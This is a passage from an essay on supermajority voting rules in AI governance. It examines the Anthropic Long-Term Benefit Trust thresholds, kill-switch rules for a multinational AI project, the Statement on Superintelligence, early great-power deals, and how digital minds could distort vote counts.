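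Anthropic said the threshold would rise because people would gain experience of the Trust over time, and so have less need to revise it, while the stakes would grow. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, likewise mentions a growing need for commitment as the technology becomes more powerful. It also presents the stockholders' power as protection against the trustees.

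The point about experience is good in principle, because people have a chance to find a new rule's faults if it is easy to revise at first and gradually becomes harder to change. But the threshold should then rise only if the rule has worked, and Anthropic's schedule depended on money and dates instead. The Trust's final phase began eight months after the board found that the company had raised $6 billion, and would have begun in May 2027 at the latest. The higher thresholds applied a year after the final phase began. The Trust also started slowly, which left less experience to learn from. Its first choice of a director was due in September 2023, but the company announced it in May 2024.

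Higher stakes are a weaker reason, because as AI becomes more powerful, dismantling a good Trust and being stuck with a bad one both become more harmful. The argument works only for someone who already trusts the trustees more than the stockholders.

The thresholds later changed. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the charter Anthropic adopted in September 2026 had no provision letting stockholders override the Trust, so any such power had to be in the trust agreement. The company then prepared to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), from October, set out five classes of stock, and *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), from November, kept them. The Trust's class elects a majority of the board. The founders' class has 50.1% of the general vote, and a class for other employees votes only on a few matters.

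Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the October document that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. On that reading, insiders can now do what once required 85% of all votes or the agreement of several groups of investors. How well a supermajority protected the Trust therefore depended heavily on who the voters were.

The founders' 50.1% of the general vote comes from a single share with no claim on profits. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each of the seven founders also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, together roughly a tenth of the company. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Amazon owns 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, both without general voting rights. If a company with this structure required 85% of the general vote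 to change a rule, the founders could block a change alone but would need about 70% of the other votes to pass one. Stock like Amazon's and Google's, more than a quarter of the total, would not count in the vote.

### Less agreement to stop than to act

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an AI system that would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and would then act where those wishes agreed strongly enough. The system would consider how strong and clear a preference was as well as how many people held it, so a weak and confused preference shared by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. Yudkowsky also thought that less agreement should be needed to stop the system from doing something than to get it to act.

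Ordinary supermajority rules have a similar bias against action, but Yudkowsky was comparing informed wishes that an AI system would have to predict and could predict wrongly. People can usually try again after a mistaken refusal, but they may not be able to after a mistaken action by a very powerful system.

The same asymmetry could appear in MacAskill's project, where the leaders of every founding member would have access to the kill switches. If each could use a switch alone, one of the nine founders could stop what two thirds had approved, which might make stopping the project too easy. If each founder had an independent 5% chance of stopping the project by mistake in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 37%. Requiring three founders to act together would reduce that chance to under 1%, but a founder that noticed a real danger would have to convince two others in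 time.

The harm from a mistaken stop depends mainly on how long it lasts. A week's pause does little harm in most cases, so it could be reasonable to require very little support for one. An indefinite halt can do great harm if it delays a cure for a fatal disease, and one founder's objection seems a poor reason to impose it. Letting one founder do so would recreate Poland's *liberum veto*. A project could instead let one member start a short pause and require more members to extend it.

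A wider public debate about stopping AI development began in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably.

The signatories set conditions for lifting the ban but none for adopting it. Making a rule easy to adopt and hard to repeal is easier to defend for this ban than for a permanent rule, because people could still decide later whether to build superintelligence, while building it might take that choice away. People who could have benefited from the technology would still lose out by waiting, and some would die before the ban ended.

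It makes sense to ask for scientific consensus and public support separately. Most voters have little evidence of their own about whether a system is safe, which is a factual question, and scientists have no special authority over whether people should want the system. A single vote would combine these questions, so someone might vote yes because they trusted the engineers, or because they wanted what the system could do and hadn't thought about its safety.

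The phrase "strong public buy-in" gives no number, and the signatories didn't specify whose support should count or how to measure it. Some vagueness probably helped people with very different politics to sign. But if the ban became law, a government eager to proceed could call 55% support strong, while its opponents could reject 75%. Medieval electors had the same trouble with the "sounder part" of a vote. The signatories could leave the figure open for now, but people would need to settle it before anyone asked to lift the ban.

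### A vote now, a vote later or an early deal

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued against letting humanity settle its long-term future in an immediate binding vote. The general case for waiting is that people will understand more once they have had time to reflect, lived with advanced AI, and learned what it makes possible. A vote held now, even a fair one with a 90% majority, would give today's beliefs authority over people who knew much more.

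Waiting preserves option value only if no country or company can lock in its own values while everyone else reflects. People who want a later vote therefore need an agreement now to keep the question open, and a way to enforce it.

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has made a case for some earlier commitments. finm (2026) explains in *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* that some deals benefit both sides only while neither knows the outcome. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract before lightning strikes the house, but afterwards the insurer has no reason to sign.

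The same reasoning might apply to rivals such as the United States and China. Suppose that one of two powers will end up with all future resources, that each has an even chance of winning, and that each values a share of the resources at the square root of that share. The gamble is then worth 50% as much as having everything, while a guaranteed half is worth about 71% as much. A guaranteed quarter is worth the same as the gamble, so each power would accept any guaranteed share above 25%.

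| First power's chance of winning everything | Shares for the first power that both would accept |
|---|---|
| 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 70% | 49% to 91% |
| 90% | 81% to 99% |
| 100% | None |

The range of deals that both sides would accept shrinks as the winner becomes clearer, so in theory both should want a deal as early as possible. But each may think it is the likely winner. If both powers in the example believe they have a 90% chance of winning, each will demand at least 81%, and no division can satisfy both.

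Forethought also considers deals about how rich the future will be, in which a party that minds risk less takes on more of it in return for a higher expected share. A third type of deal depends on moral uncertainty: someone who cares about the future mostly if a particular moral view is correct could give up influence in other cases to gain more in that one. The parties would need a judge they both trusted to decide which view was correct, and Forethought suggests that advanced AI might do this.

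According to finm, the best reason to make such deals is that they improve the prospects of all the parties and hurt nobody else. It is doubtful that a deal between great powers would hurt nobody else. The United States and China have about a fifth of the world's people. An agreement to divide future resources between them might be better for everyone else than rule by one of them, and finm expects it to produce a more varied world. But it could also remove whatever chance the other four fifths had of a share, without giving them any say.

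Forethought recognises that people could make these commitments before they are wise enough to judge them. It suggests requiring proof that the parties understand the terms, capping the share of future resources anyone can stake, and voiding deals that were clearly misconceived when made. The last safeguard has to be narrow. If the winning power could leave because it no longer needed protection, the deal would be like an insurance policy that the insurer could cancel after a fire. So a court, or an AI system in its place, would have to decide whether a deal was foolish from the start or merely turned out badly for somebody.

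In a comment on the proposal, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested agreeing only on general principles of exchange and trusting wiser people to interpret them later. This would preserve more of the value of waiting, but later interpreters could take back what one side thought it had secured, so the parties would need to trust them a great deal. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, argued that if the United States and China were willing to cooperate on superintelligence, they should agree not to build it until there was broad consensus that it was safe. The case for waiting supports such a deal much more than it supports a division of resources, because the deal postpones the final choice.

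Forethought's reasoning also supports choosing a voting rule early. As in Buchanan and Tullock's model, people who don't yet know which side they will be on could agree on how humanity would make a permanent commitment, and decide later which commitment to make.

### Who or what counts

Any supermajority rule must specify a denominator, the total from which the required share is calculated. The choice of denominator already affects how hard national constitutions are to amend, but the options differ far more when a vote is meant to bind everyone. The figures below use current populations and the 193 member states of the United Nations.

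| What two thirds is a share of | A group that could pass a measure | A group that could block one |
|---|---|---|
| States | The 129 smallest states, with about 8% of the world's people | The 65 smallest states, with about 1% |
| People | Any two thirds of the world's people | India and China, with about 35% |
| Equity in MacAskill's project, if all of it votes | The nine founders, with about 9% | The United States, with about 4% |

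The figures for India and China are based on all their people voting the same way, which is unlikely in a free ballot but quite possible if governments cast the votes. MacAskill accepts that his founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. The reserve for other countries does little to correct this. India, with nearly 18% of the world's people, would receive about 0.9% of the equity if every country were in good standing.

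Counting states also assumes that each government represents its whole population. Even California's legislators did not do so on local taxes, and many governments are far less answerable to their people than California's. But if people were counted instead, the largest countries could outvote everyone else on a matter that affected small island states most. Requiring two thirds of states and two thirds of people would guard against both results, though every group in the "could block" column of the first two rows would then have a veto.

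Digital minds would make the number of people much less stable. Finnveden and colleagues expect that AGI could make it possible to preserve whole minds, including copies of human brains. If digital minds could vote and anyone could copy them, supporters of a measure could create more voters instead of persuading existing ones.

If four billion humans voted and split evenly, supporters would need two billion digital voters on their side to reach two thirds, and 16 billion to reach 90%. That is eight times as many, so if the number of digital voters doubled every year, the higher threshold would delay the result by only three years. No percentage short of unanimity gives lasting protection against a side that can create its own voters, and under unanimity a single digital voter could block any proposal.

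One response is to give digital minds no vote. This would be easy to justify for systems that have no interests, but much harder for a mind that could suffer under a permanent rule, or for a digital copy of a person who had been entitled to vote the day before. Another response is to give each original mind one vote, shared with all its copies. That makes sense if votes count as evidence. But if votes are meant to protect interests, a million copies that can each be harmed have a million interests at stake, and copies that live different lives will gradually come to want different things.

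If voters never died, a supermajority's decisions could also stay in force longer. In the earlier example based on Jefferson's argument, a rule passed with 67% of the vote could eventually be repealed by a two-thirds majority as the original voters died. If the original 100 voters live forever and keep their opinions, a two-thirds repeal requires at least 101 new voters, all opposed to the rule, compared with 35 for a repeal by simple majority.
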